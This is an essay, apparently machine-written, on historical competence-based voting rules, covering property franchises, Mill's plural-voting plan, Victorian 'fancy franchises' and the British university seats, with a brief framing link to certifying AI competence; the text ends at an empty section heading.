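# Voting rights that depended on knowledge: the historical record and its lessons for certifying machine competence

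## What a competence franchise is and how to examine one

A franchise is the right to vote and the rules for who has it. Most democracies now give one vote to every adult citizen. In the nineteenth century the right usually depended on wealth, and a man could vote if he owned land, rented a valuable enough house or paid enough tax. A competence franchise instead makes the vote, or the number of votes a person has, depend on evidence of knowledge or ability, such as a university degree, a school diploma, membership of a learned profession or a pass in a reading test. Britain, Belgium, a number of American states, most of Latin America and parts of British Africa all had one at some time.

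This historical record is newly relevant because some people argue that governments should trust sufficiently competent AI systems with public decisions. Doing so would require someone to certify that a system is competent, as election officials once certified people.

### The property rules that came first

Most reformers who proposed competence criteria did so in countries that already restricted the vote by wealth. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?*, estimates that at the general election of 1847 at most 16.6 per cent of adult men in the United Kingdom were on the electoral register, with 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland. Women and everyone under twenty-one, about three-quarters of the population, had no vote. Most of the qualifications depended on property, and the same qualification could have very different effects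 in different places. In the boroughs, a man could vote if he occupied a house worth £10 a year in rent. That rule put at most 9 per cent of adult men on the register in Stoke and 25 per cent in Lambeth, because London property was worth more.

Belgium was far more restrictive. The Belgian Senate's *De 1831 à 1893. Qui paie assez, décide* ("who pays enough, decides") puts the men who qualified to vote by paying tax at 1 to 1.5 per cent of the whole population between 1831 and 1848. After the state cut the required tax to the constitutional minimum in 1848, they were still just under 2 per cent.

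The United States was the main exception. According to Engerman and Sokoloff's *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (2001), only three states still had a property qualification by 1840, and one of them, North Carolina, kept it only for certain state offices. But states often replaced wealth rules with racial ones. Delaware, Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Pennsylvania shut out Black voters while easing their economic requirements. In Latin America, literacy requirements usually replaced property requirements. Ecuador, for instance, made this change in 1861 and kept its literacy requirement until 1978.

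The older English argument for property requirements, as Engerman and Sokoloff describe it, was based on landowners' stake in the community rather than their knowledge. It treated a community rather like a business corporation, where landowners should decide because they had a lasting interest in its welfare, as shareholders do. Others took wealth as a sign of a capable mind, and the two ideas were always closely related. Chile's rules of 1859 made the reverse inference, presuming that any man who could read had enough income to vote.

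Defenders of wealth rules also often told the people left out that they could work to qualify. *Conquered or Granted* (2009), a statistical history of how countries widened the vote, quotes the French statesman François Guizot's retort to critics of the tax qualification: "Get rich!" In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern voter exam in much the same way, by arguing that almost anyone willing to make the effort could pass it.

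### Epistocracy and plural voting

David Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy*, formed the word "epistocracy" from the Greek *epistēmē*, knowledge, to name rule by those who know best. Later writers use it more or less strictly. For Brennan, a state is epistocratic to the extent that its laws require knowledge and competence of those who hold political power, so every democracy that bars children from voting is already a weak epistocracy. *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, a recent paper, describes epistocracy as a system that gives people a say in proportion to their competence. Here the word covers both uses and means any system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence. Such a system need not involve voters, and Plato's philosopher-kings would be epistocrats too. A competence franchise is the electoral form of epistocracy.

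Plural voting is a system in which some voters may cast more votes than others in the same election. The extra votes need not depend on competence. Victorian Britain allowed a man with qualifying property in several constituencies to vote in each of them, and Spychal cites contemporary estimates that about a tenth of registered electors could do so. In 1892 the MP George Shaw-Lefevre told the House of Commons that he had five votes. Four came from property he owned or occupied in different places, and only the fifth, which came from his university, had anything to do with learning.

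### How the rules differ

A competence franchise can take the vote away from people who fall short of its standard, or it can let them keep their vote and give others extra votes. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, a paper critical of the idea, describes the same two options. Chile used the first from 1885 to 1970, denying the vote to men who could not read. The best-known proposal for the second is John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes.

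Whether the second is milder depends on the numbers. In a town of 1,000 adults where 100 hold a diploma, letting only diploma holders vote gives them all the power. If everyone votes and each diploma holder gets three votes, the 100 cast 300 votes out of 1,200, a quarter of the total. If each gets ten votes, they cast 1,000 out of 1,900 and can outvote everybody else combined, although nobody has lost a vote.

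The rules also differ in the evidence they accept. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, points out that an epistocrat must say what political competence is and then find a way to identify the people who have it. The word "criterion" can refer to either the quality a rule is meant to pick out or the evidence it accepts for that quality, and much confusion comes from switching between the two meanings.

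Some rules rely on a proxy, an indirect sign of competence such as a degree, an occupation or property. Voters for the English university seats in Parliament qualified by their standing in the university. They needed no property, as ECPPEC's *University Constituencies* notes, and nobody examined what they knew about public affairs. Other rules test competence directly. Brennan imagines something like a driving exam, with questions on basic social science and the candidates.

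Proxies are easy to check. Estlund thinks Mill's plan has an advantage in favouring the educated rather than the wise, because identifying the wise is itself a serious problem. A direct test may come closer to the quality wanted, but somebody has to write the questions and mark the answers. A reading test is hard to classify because it tests reading directly but is only a proxy for political judgement.

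Competence franchises also differ in how many steps they have. Brennan's exam has a single threshold, and only people who pass can vote. Belgium after 1893 used a graded scale that gave men over twenty-five one, two or three votes. A single threshold treats people on either side of it as different in kind when they may be almost identical. Engerman and Sokoloff suggest this as one reason why American frontier states gave up wealth qualifications, since it was hard to find a meaningful threshold where most men owned similar amounts. A graded scale makes each step smaller, but its designers have to choose and defend more thresholds.

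These choices are largely independent of one another. British graduates got an extra vote because they held a degree, which served as a proxy for competence with a single threshold. Under Brennan's proposal, people who failed a direct test of competence, also with a single threshold, would lose the vote altogether. The Belgian scheme combined extra votes, proxies and a graded scale.

### Two kinds of error

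Any test can go wrong in two ways. False exclusion is the rejection of someone competent, and false admission is the passing of someone who is not. An invented example shows how the two relate. Suppose 100 people apply to vote, and suppose (as no real official could) that we know 60 of them are competent and 40 are not. They sit a test, with these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
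| Competent | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Not competent | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The test misjudges 17 people, with 9 false exclusions (competent people who fail) and 8 false admissions (incompetent people who pass). When the examiners raise the pass mark, false admissions fall to 2 but false exclusions double to 18, so the total number of errors rises to 20.

Whether the harder test is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the two kinds count equally, the easier test is better, with an error total of 17 against 20. If a false admission counts double, the harder test is better, with a weighted total of 22 against 25. Choosing the weights requires judging how much harm an incompetent voter does to everyone else and how great a wrong it is to deny a competent person the vote.

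Errors can also fall mostly on one group, which the totals don't show. Suppose half the applicants taking the easier test come from a town and half from the countryside, with 30 competent people in each half. If 29 of the competent townspeople pass and only 22 of the competent country people do, the test still makes 9 false exclusions, but 8 of them are people from the countryside.

In practice an official sees only the bottom row of the table, 59 passes and 41 failures. To fill in the rest, the official would need to know independently who was competent, and would then have little need for the test.

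Real rules make both errors, including rules that almost nobody minds. Brennan's example is the voting age, which excludes some seventeen-year-olds who would vote well and admits plenty of adults who vote badly. He calls this a real injustice, though not a horrible one. He also describes a false exclusion that would be hard to avoid with a voter exam. A woman he calls Sally knows nothing about the candidates, except that her clever, reasonable and well-qualified sister supports some of them. If Sally votes as her sister does, she may be voting competently, but she would still fail an exam on the candidates. With a graded scale, the errors also vary in size, since a person can have one vote too many or two too few.

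### Five questions to ask of each case

Error counts of this kind rarely exist for historical franchises, but the records usually show who held which powers over the test. The following chapters therefore cover the same five questions for each case: who chose the criterion, who applied it, who was exempt, who could appeal, and who could change the standard.

The choice of criterion matters because those who choose it can often foresee who will fail. An assembly may have good reasons for a criterion and still know which party it will help. When Latin American states adopted literacy requirements, very few of their people could read. Engerman and Sokoloff find that the voting rules of the period, including literacy requirements, effectively barred most wage-earners and most Native Americans. They judge that the designers clearly meant to exclude particular groups.

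Applying a rule is separate from writing it, and is usually done by different people. Spychal explains that in England and Wales after 1832, a man's place on the register depended not only on his house but also on a yearly fee of one shilling, whether parish officers sent in reliable tax returns, how well the local party was organised, and how strict the revising barristers were, the lawyers who reviewed the register at annual courts. Maine's constitutional convention of 1819 gave up wealth qualifications partly because, the delegates complained, such rules were in practice too often "relaxed or strained to suit the purposes of the day".

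Capture, the worst outcome here, is control of a criterion or its application by people who gain from who passes and who fails. Brennan favours voter exams but accepts that they would invite capture. A party in power might use the exam against its opponents' voters, and interest groups might fight for control of the agency that ran it.

Exemptions need a separate question because they can make a rule that looks even-handed unequal. On the eve of the Civil War, New York required Black men to own $250 of property to vote but had no property requirement for white men. Anyone who looked only at the amount would badly misread that law.

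An appeal is the main remedy for an individual mistake. Its value depends on whether it goes to someone other than the official who made the decision, what it costs, whether the applicant learns the reason for the refusal, and whether an answer comes before polling day. There also needs to be a procedure for correcting false admissions. Spychal reports that the registration systems set up in Ireland and Scotland in 1832 were so cumbersome that it became almost impossible to strike dead voters off the roll. Parliament overhauled the Irish system in 1850 and the Scottish ones in 1856 and 1861.

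The last thing to examine is the power to change the standard. Legislatures can loosen or tighten it. Chile dropped both its wealth and its literacy requirements in the 1870s, and within a few years the share of the population that voted more than tripled. That increase alone doesn't show how much each requirement had mattered. But in 1885 Chile brought back the literacy requirement without the wealth requirement, and the share of people on the register fell sharply, which Engerman and Sokoloff attribute to the literacy rule.

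Standards can also drift without anyone voting to change them. Imperial Brazil set an income requirement of 100 milreis in 1824 and doubled it in 1846, but inflation reduced its real value so much that, according to *Conquered or Granted*, nearly everyone except beggars and vagabonds earned enough to qualify.

An educational standard poses a further problem because the people who meet it elect the government that runs the schools. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* quotes an American legislator who warned, after the abolition of slavery, that a state could require voters to be educated and then fail to educate the people it had freed. Engerman and Sokoloff suggest that literacy requirements in Latin America may similarly have given ruling elites another reason not to pay for public schools.

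## John Stuart Mill's plan for extra votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) believed that every adult, including women, should have a vote and that educated people should have several. He set out the plan in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), a pamphlet written for an upcoming parliamentary debate on a reform bill, and reworked it in chapter VIII of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He offered it as a picture of the best system, against which people could judge more modest reforms, and did not expect Parliament to adopt it soon.

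### Why everyone should vote, but not equally

Mill began by arguing that denying people the vote harms them. Rulers have to consider voters' wishes, and even honest rulers are usually too busy to think much about anyone else. People without a vote also miss the education that politics gives. A labourer whose work is all routine can learn from political discussion that distant events affect his life, but candidates have no reason to address him if he cannot vote. In 1861 Mill added that, as a matter of justice, someone who has to pay taxes and obey the law, and may have to fight, is entitled to have his opinion counted "at its worth, though not at more than its worth".

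Most democratic reformers concluded from this that votes should be equal, because everyone has an equal interest in good government and so an equal claim to control over his own government. Mill replied that a vote gives a person as much control over everyone else's life as over his own. He argued that nobody has a right to such power over others, and that a person's claim to it depends on how well he would use it. Since people differ in this, their claims differ too.

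In 1861 Mill compared politics to a business in which two people have a joint interest but disagree, so one has to give way. If that is an injustice, he thought, it is a smaller one when the person with the worse judgement yields. In politics, he argued, nobody has to yield completely, because every opinion can be counted and some can be given more weight than others. He thought people would accept this because, although anyone would feel insulted at being left out altogether, only a fool would be offended by the idea that someone else understood the subject better.

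Mill had two more reasons for extra votes. Manual labourers would be the great majority of voters under universal suffrage, and he feared that they would pass laws in the interest of their own class. He also thought that people learn what to respect from their constitution, and that equal voting would lead them to think ignorance deserved as much power as knowledge. The first reason depends on how large the classes are and how they vote, but the second would apply in any society where some people know more than others.

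### The scale of 1859 and the entry test

The pamphlet gives a scale based mainly on occupation:

| Voter | Votes |
|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 1 |
| Skilled labourer | 2 |
| Foreman or superintendent | perhaps 3 |
| Farmer, manufacturer or trader | 3 or 4 |
| Lawyer, doctor, clergyman, writer, artist or public official | 5 or 6 |
| University graduate or elected member of a learned society | at least as many as a professional |

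Mill's plan required a test even for a single vote. Anyone applying to register would have to copy a sentence of English in front of the registering officer and do a sum in the "rule of three", finding a fourth number from three others in proportion. (If 3 yards of cloth cost 12 shillings, what do 5 yards cost?) This test was the part of the plan that Mill wanted Parliament to enact at once. He suggested giving the vote to every householder who could pass, man or woman, or at least to those in houses worth £5 a year. People already on the register would be exempt, so working-class applicants would have had to prove something that no existing voter had ever had to prove.

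Two years later Mill explained why the test should go no further. He would have liked every voter to know some geography, some general history and the country's institutions. But schooling in those subjects was not open to everyone, and he knew of no trustworthy way to find out who had learned them. Trying to test for them, he wrote, would lead to "partiality, chicanery, and every kind of fraud". He thought it better to give everybody the vote, or even refuse it to everybody, than to let an official decide person by person. He considered copying a sentence and doing a sum simple enough that fixed rules and full publicity would keep the registrar honest.

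Mill wanted this test even where the state had not provided schools. He admitted that this was a hardship, but he thought people should bear it because universal teaching had to come before universal voting. He did not explain how people who couldn't vote because they couldn't read would get a government to provide the schools.

Some of his other exclusions had little to do with knowledge. He would have denied the vote to people who paid no taxes, bankrupts who had not paid their debts, and anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years or so. Mill thought people who paid no taxes would be careless with other people's money. To keep the tax rule from shutting out the poor, he suggested a small direct tax on every adult.

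### The safeguards of 1861

The book has no numerical scale. Mill now wrote only of "two or more votes" for the higher occupations. He said the exact number was not very important and declined to be bound by the details, but he was much more careful about the conditions.

Mill opposed giving extra votes for property, except as a "temporary makeshift". He accepted that richer people were on average better educated, but he thought wealth depended far more on luck than on merit, and he expected any link with money to discredit the whole principle of extra votes. The exception was large, since he would have let property owners keep their votes in several constituencies until a truer test of education was available. As an intermediate step, he proposed letting graduates and members of the professions register in any constituency they liked and vote there as well as at home.

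Mill suggested that people should have to practise an occupation for some time, say three years, before it earned them extra votes, so that they couldn't take it up in name only. Members of professions with a serious entrance examination could receive the extra votes at once.

Mill also called it "absolutely necessary" that the poorest person in the country be able to claim extra votes by passing a voluntary examination, open to all. Oxford and Cambridge already ran local examinations that could serve this purpose. The examination would let an able labourer appeal against the presumption that labourers are less intelligent, but Mill provided no appeal against the examiners themselves. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his reason for using occupation as a measure of intelligence, which was that the country had no trustworthy system of general examination.

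Mill's last condition was that the people with extra votes, or the class to which they mainly belonged, must never be able to use those votes to outweigh everyone else. He wanted the educated to have enough power to protect themselves from class legislation by the uneducated, but not enough to pass class legislation of their own.

A group of well-known writers and scientists had petitioned the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, to give the educated professions a large number of their own MPs, much as the universities already had. Mill rejected this rival scheme outright. In a footnote to the pamphlet, he warned that it would make educated people unpopular and set their MPs permanently against everybody else's. He also doubted that educated people would choose well, because learned bodies, in his experience, preferred "well-tutored and inoffensive mediocrities" to people of genius.

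### Does the scale respect the limit?

An invented town of 100 voters shows how the numbers of 1859 fare under the limit of 1861:

| Group | People | Votes each | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled labourers | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Skilled labourers | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Foremen | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Traders | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Professionals | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | | 163 |

The 30 people with extra votes hold 93 of the 163 votes, or 57 per cent. If they all vote together, they can outvote the 70 unskilled labourers. Mill's wording covers everyone "privileged" by the extra votes, so on a literal reading the scale breaks his limit.

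But Mill was worried about class legislation, and a skilled labourer with two votes is still a wage-earner. If skilled labourers count as working class, the upper group shrinks to the foremen, traders and professionals, who hold 63 of the 163 votes, or 39 per cent, well inside the limit. If foremen count as working class too, the traders and professionals are left with 48 votes, or 29 per cent. Where to draw the line may depend on the issue. Skilled and unskilled men might vote together on a law about strikes but against each other on a law about apprenticeships.

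The limit also becomes harder to keep as education spreads. The 30 privileged voters have 3.1 votes each on average. At that rate, a privileged group can outvote the rest once it exceeds 1/(1 + 3.1), or about 24 per cent, of the voters. Mill hoped that many more people would become educated, so a scale that met his condition at first could later break it. Somebody would then have to revise the numbers, but Mill did not say who. Baccarini and Ivanković (2015), in *Mill's Case for Plural Voting and the Need for Balanced Public Decisions*, similarly complain that Mill leaves it unclear what would keep the extra votes from going too far.

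### Occupation as a sign of intelligence

Mill conceded that nobody could reliably say which of two individuals was wiser, but he thought one could roughly compare large groups. He argued that employers were on average more intelligent than labourers, because an employer had to work with his head and a labourer mostly with his hands. He ranked bankers and merchants above shopkeepers because they had more complicated affairs to manage. He required success in the work, since merely holding a position proved nothing.

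Mill's scale could be right about the average for each occupation and still give many people the wrong number of votes. Suppose that in the same town 7 of the 70 unskilled labourers (10 per cent) and 15 of the other 30 people (50 per cent) have the political understanding that Mill was looking for. The scale then gives extra votes to 15 people who lack that understanding and a single vote to 7 who have it. The 7 could gain extra votes through the open examination, but nothing in the plan takes extra votes away from the 15.

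Even a crude proxy could do some good. Mill's scale would raise the 22 competent people's share of the vote from 22 per cent under equal voting to about a third, provided they were spread evenly through the higher occupations. This defence works only if occupation correlates with political understanding and the mistakes do not all go in the same direction, and critics have doubted both.

The Radical MP John Bright attacked the link between education and political understanding in an 1866 Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading*. He said that most of the clergy were educated men and that most of them knew very little about politics. He offered to take Mill and William Gladstone, two of the most learned men in the House, into his Lancashire factory and set them to assemble a simple machine, and said they would hardly be able to keep their fingers out of it. He meant that knowledge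 counts only in its own field. A merchant's three years of success show that he can run his own business, and he may have started with capital from his father. Mill had rejected property as a criterion because it depends so much on luck, and the same objection applies to several of the occupations on Mill's list.

Baccarini and Ivanković point out that in Mill's day the people with the most votes would nearly all have come from the upper and middle classes, so their mistakes could push in one direction. Mill himself argued that even a well-meaning employer cannot see a worker's problems as the worker sees them. If so, they argue, educated voters have the same limitation and could hardly act as neutral judges between the classes. At most, plural voting could achieve an even balance between two classes, each bargaining for itself. Estlund's later objection to epistocracy is also based on biases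 that educated voters may share.

### Did Mill mean it to last?

Many of Mill's readers have thought he meant plural voting only to ease the change from a restricted franchise to a universal one. Miller (2015), in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government*, names seven scholars who hold some version of this view and argues that they are wrong. One of them, Jonathan Riley, suggests that Mill could accept simple majority voting once every citizen had reached a certain standard of education. In Miller's view, Mill thought plural voting should accompany universal suffrage indefinitely, although he might have given it up if a trial had gone badly.

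Mill's 1861 book supports Miller's reading. Mill wrote that he did not regard plural voting as a temporary necessary evil, and he called equal voting "in principle wrong". He would have wanted extra votes for the educated even if proportional representation had protected every minority.

Mill was less sure of the plan in his autobiography, published in 1873. He admitted that it would face "strong, possibly conclusive, objections" until a national system of education could define and certify the different grades of knowledge. Once such a system existed, the plan would perhaps not be needed. He also recalled that he had never discussed the idea with his wife, Harriet Taylor Mill, on whose judgement he relied, and did not know whether she would have agreed. Wendy Donner, another of the seven, concludes that he was never firmly committed to it. Miller thinks it much more likely that he was convinced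 at first and began to doubt some years later, and this better fits his blunt language in 1859 and 1861.

Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, asks why Mill should have given everyone even one vote. If the purpose of voting is good government, a person with no political understanding has nothing to add and may do harm. Turner compares such a person to himself emailing the manager of Manchester United with advice on team selection, where he could not complain if the manager ignored him. Yet Mill held that denying someone any vote is an insult and an injustice. The philosopher David Brink had already asked why anyone who minds being a "nobody" should not also mind being a "lesser somebody".

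Turner's answer is that people use votes both to inform Parliament of their interests and experience and to influence policy. Everyone is the best authority on his own needs and experience, so everyone must have at least one vote to make them known. Judging policy takes competence, so competent people get more votes. On this reading, a person with only one vote has no cause for offence, because the state still asks what he needs, but a person with no vote does, because the state treats his interests as not worth asking about. Since a single vote might otherwise communicate nothing, the scheme needs something like the proportional system designed by Mill's contemporary Thomas Hare, under which even scattered minorities could elect an MP.

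This reading makes better sense of Mill than most do, but it is hard to reconcile with his entry test. A man who cannot read still knows what it is like to be poor. Turner replies that Mill thought such a man unable to pursue even his own interests intelligently, and so unable to choose someone to speak for him. But that reply makes even the first vote depend on competence, which it was not supposed to require.

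### How the plan was received

In his autobiography, Mill wrote that plural voting "has found favour with nobody". He explained that those who wanted unequal votes wanted them based on property rather than knowledge. By 1865 he was giving more weight to other safeguards, and in a letter that Miller cites, he wrote that Hare's system mattered more to him for the present than plural voting.

That year he stood for Parliament in Westminster on a programme of votes for all adults who could read and write, proper representation for minorities, and working-class control of half the House of Commons. He hoped that when workers and employers clashed, a fair-minded minority on one side would join whichever side was right. The Spectator's *Mr. Mill's Plan of Reform* agreed with him about the reading test and minorities, but thought the half share would be a disaster. Working-class MPs would vote as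 a bloc on wages, the magazine argued, while the other half was a loose alliance of lawyers, philanthropists and employers, so one defector would give the bloc its way. If so, limiting the working classes to half the seats would not produce the balance of power Mill wanted.

### The "fancy franchises"

Governments did propose votes for educated people in these years, though usually only one vote each. Critics called them "fancy franchises", a name that also covered votes for savers and investors. Hawkins's *Benjamin Disraeli, Parliamentary Reform Speech, House of Commons, February 28, 1859* lists several from the Conservative government's 1859 bill. University graduates and ministers of religion would have qualified, as would anyone with a pension of £20 a year, £60 in a savings bank or £50 in shares or stock. The Liberal leader Lord John Russell had proposed similar votes in 1854. Neither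 bill passed. Mill objected to mixing learning and money in this way, since both bills treated a degree and a savings account as signs of much the same thing.

In 1866 James Clay, the Liberal MP for Hull, made the proposal closest to Mill's entry test. Clay wanted to give the vote in cities and boroughs to anyone who passed an examination in simple arithmetic, including sums of money, and writing from dictation. The Civil Service Commissioners, who examined candidates for government jobs, would run it. Existing voters would be exempt.

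Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, opposed the bill for the Liberal government, and Hansard records his objections. He estimated that the process would take an applicant about two years and cost between ten shillings and a pound, counting lost wages as well as the 3s. 1d. in fees. He also objected that young men fresh from school would pass while their fathers, who had paid for the schooling, failed, and that a man who passed at twenty-one would keep his vote for life, even if he had forgotten everything by fifty.

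To show how hard the arithmetic was, Gladstone asked how many MPs could divide £1,330 17s. 6d. by £2 13s. 8d., the kind of question they might set for labourers. Lord Robert Montagu, a Conservative who supported the bill, protested that nobody could divide by a sum of money, but the division is possible and gives just under 496.

The Liberal MP George Denman had signed the petition to Palmerston for separate educated constituencies, but he had since changed his mind. He said an easy test would let in forgers, who write beautifully. A harder one would have to include history, and he argued that an examination in history would inevitably be an examination in politics. Whoever appointed the examiners could then decide who passed, and the test would become "one great and gross Government job". Mill had already given much the same risk of political control as his reason for keeping his own test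 so simple.

Much of the support for Clay's bill came from Conservatives who did not want more working men to vote. Viscount Cranborne, the future prime minister Lord Salisbury, said openly that he and his allies hoped to use franchises like Clay's to reduce "the power of mere numbers". Clay's examination was meant as an extra way to get the vote, but they wanted to make new working-class voters pass it. The Liberal minister George Goschen said that the bill combined "the maximum of Liberal profession with the minimum of Liberal result". James Whiteside, the Conservative member for Dublin University, read out long passages of Mill's pamphlet in favour of a test. He was less persuaded by the extra votes, joking that Mill probably thought one lawyer worth five knife-grinders.

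The government's own reform bill failed that year, and Benjamin Disraeli introduced another for the Conservatives in 1867. According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 2 March, he proposed four new franchises. One was for educated people such as clergymen, graduates and certificated schoolmasters. The others were for anyone with £50 in government funds, £30 kept in a savings bank for a year, or a direct tax bill of at least twenty shillings. The government had also suggested a "principle of plurality", under which a man with two qualifications in the same constituency could cast two votes there, but Disraeli withdrew it in the same speech.

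Three of the four qualifications were financial, so this second vote would often have gone to men simply for having money. Most adults would still have had no vote. Mill had warned in 1859 that plural voting without universal suffrage would create "an oligarchy within an oligarchy". In the debates of 1867 he took up several causes, including Hare's system, which The Spectator admired in principle.

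The educational franchise lasted until the end of May. Sir Roundell Palmer, who as Attorney General had spoken against the Conservatives' use of Clay's bill, opposed the franchise, and The Spectator reported that the fancy franchises "collapsed" as soon as he challenged them. By then Parliament had agreed to give lodgers a vote, which covered many educated men without houses of their own. The educational vote would also have gone to young men still living with their parents, which opponents saw as a step towards votes for all men. Disraeli then gave up the votes for savers and fundholders under very little pressure, remarking that the afternoon had gone so well that he would like to finish that part of the bill.

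According to Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, the law that finally passed gave many working-class men the vote by setting a new financial standard. University electors were still the only people who had a vote because of their education.

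## The British university seats, 1603 to 1950

When the "fancy franchises" collapsed in 1867, university graduates had been electing their own MPs for more than 250 years, and they went on doing so until 1950. A university constituency had no territory. Its electors were the university's graduates, wherever they lived, and a graduate who also had a qualifying house or land could vote there too. James I gave Oxford and Cambridge two seats each in 1603. Later changes took the total to fifteen, and then back to twelve when most of Ireland left the United Kingdom:

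| Year | Change | Total seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1603 | Oxford and Cambridge, two each | 4 |
| 1801 | Dublin, one | 5 |
| 1832 | Dublin, a second | 6 |
| 1868 | London, one; the four Scottish universities, two between them | 9 |
| 1918 | Other English universities, two between them; Wales, Belfast and the National University of Ireland, one each; Scotland, a third | 15 |
| 1922 | Dublin and the National University of Ireland leave | 12 |

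Oxford had about 500 electors in the later eighteenth century, about 2,500 in 1831 and 6,500 by 1910. After a reform in 1918, its register grew from 7,907 that year to 15,770 in 1929 and 28,865 in 1945. The Labour Home Secretary, James Chuter Ede, told the Commons that the twelve university seats had 228,769 electors in total (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 February 1948 vol 447 cc839-947*, 1948). That was less than 1 per cent of the country's electors.

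Each university MP therefore had about 19,000 electors, a third of the average elsewhere. Measured in MPs per elector, a university vote was worth about three ordinary votes, and a graduate who also voted in their home constituency had as much weight as four ordinary voters. Mill's scale of 1859 would have given the same person at least five votes.

The Representation of the People Act 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over twenty-one and to many women over thirty. It also limited plural voting to two votes per person at a general election, one at home and one for either a business address or a university. Shaw-Lefevre, who had five votes in 1892, would have lost three of them.

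### What the seats were for

James believed that the universities should have members in Parliament because its decisions often affected them. On this reasoning, a university was like a borough with property and privileges to protect, and a degree mattered because it showed that the voter belonged to the university. The reasoning did not depend on graduates understanding politics better than other people.

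By the twentieth century many defenders of the seats believed that graduates were especially qualified to vote. Sir John Anderson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who sat for the Scottish universities, argued in 1948 that there was nothing undemocratic in "classifying voters according to their personal and individual quality". He accepted that nobody could do this for the whole population, but he thought it possible for graduates, whose education had gone further than most people's.

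These two reasons call for different electorates. To protect the universities, the vote should go to the people who work in them, rather than to a country clergyman who left Oxford forty years ago. To represent educated opinion, it should go to educated people of every kind. The actual electorate suited neither purpose well. Parliament moved towards the second in 1868 and 1918 by adding newer universities, but it gave no such seats to other educated groups. In March 1948 Herbert Morrison, the Leader of the House, argued in the debate printed in Hansard as *Clause I Constituencies and Electors* that the universities had no more right to their own MPs than lawyers, doctors or the old scholars' association of his elementary school in Stockwell.

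The older reason never quite disappeared. Kenneth Pickthorn, a historian who sat for Cambridge, pointed out in the same debate that universities now depended on large Treasury grants. He thought academic freedom would be in great danger if their only channel to the government was vice-chancellors negotiating with ministers, and university MPs provided a second one. Morrison could see no connection between academic freedom and university MPs. Ronald Chamberlain, a Labour MP who had also studied at Cambridge, agreed that the universities deserved a voice but wanted their senates to nominate members to a reformed House of Lords, which would have served the universities' interests without giving any graduate a second vote.

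### Who counted as a graduate

Parliament gave graduates the vote but left the universities to decide who graduated. Before 1918, Oxford's electors were men with a doctorate or an MA. By the nineteenth century, a BA could become an MA after a few years by paying a fee. The requirement therefore excluded graduates who could not or would not pay, but an MA was no better evidence of knowledge than a BA.

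The vote also depended on religion. Christopher Hollis, a Conservative MP who wanted to keep the seats, conceded that the old universities had once been "the close preserve of the Church of England". Until 1871 a Baptist or a Catholic could not obtain the vote at Oxford or Cambridge, however learned he was, because he would not accept the Church's doctrines. Hollis thought the MA rule kept the university electorates largely clerical from then until the First World War.

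At Cambridge, the government could also create voters, because the Crown had the power to confer doctorates there. After George I came to the throne in 1714, the Whigs used this power to capture the university's politics. The Crown had no such power at Oxford, which stayed Tory.

Women sat university examinations for decades before the old universities would give them degrees. Oxford began to do so in 1920, and Cambridge did not admit women fully until 1948. The 1918 Act let women qualify for the university vote by examination instead of a degree, and around 400 did so at Oxford. Parliament could evidently grant the vote without relying on a university's decision to award a degree. Even so, Pickthorn estimated in 1948 that about nine-tenths of the university electorate was male.

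The same Act opened the vote to all graduates, including those with only a BA, but at Oxford they had to pay £1 to join the register. In 1944 an all-party conference chaired by the Speaker recommended making registration automatic and free, but Parliament never did so.

It was harder to remove a name from the register than to add one. Geoffrey Bing, a Labour MP and Oxford graduate, said that when Oxford lost touch with an elector, it kept his name for eighty years after he had entered the university, so it was only then removing men who had entered in 1867. Bing was mocking the low turnout, but keeping dead electors on the register does make turnout hard to measure. The vote was also not properly secret, because electors' names appeared on their voting papers, which candidates could inspect.

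### Conservatives, then independents

Ede's case for abolition included a list of great men whom the universities had rejected. Cambridge rejected Isaac Newton in 1705, when his Tory opponents campaigned on the slogan that the Church was in danger. It later rejected Lord Palmerston for backing the Reform Bill. Oxford rejected Robert Peel in 1829, by 755 votes to 609, for supporting Catholic emancipation, which allowed Catholics to sit in Parliament. In 1865 it rejected Gladstone by 180 votes, after he had publicly supported a wider franchise.

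Most of the professors who voted supported the losing candidates. According to Ede, 13 of 19 voted for Peel in 1829, and 24 of 34 voted for Gladstone in 1865. Gladstone also had a majority among the university's residents, but the graduates who lived elsewhere defeated him. The professors may have been no wiser than anyone else about Catholics or the franchise. But the results are a problem for the claim that education brings political judgement, because the most educated electors lost both times. A stricter rule that gave the vote only to people with university posts would probably have reversed both results.

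After Gladstone's defeat, the Conservatives or their Liberal Unionist allies took both Oxford seats without a contest at all eleven general elections from 1868 to December 1910. Cambridge's voters were no more tolerant of dissent. Bing recalled that Sir John Gorst, a distinguished Conservative who had devoted himself to education, lost his seat there because he opposed tariffs.

Independents began to win university seats in the 1920s. Eleanor Rathbone, who campaigned for family allowances, sat for the Combined English Universities from 1929 until she died in 1946. Oxford elected the humorist A. P. Herbert in 1935, and he took up divorce law reform, a subject that MPs with ordinary constituencies found risky. After the 1945 general election, eight of the twelve university MPs sat as independents of some kind. The other four were three Conservatives or Ulster Unionists and one Liberal.

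Candidates who stood as independents were not necessarily neutral. Sir Ernest Graham-Little, whom London University first elected as an independent in 1924, warned in an election address that "New progressive is but old Communist writ large". No university ever elected a Labour candidate, although George Davies joined the party after winning the University of Wales seat as a Christian Pacifist in 1923.

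### How much the voting method explains

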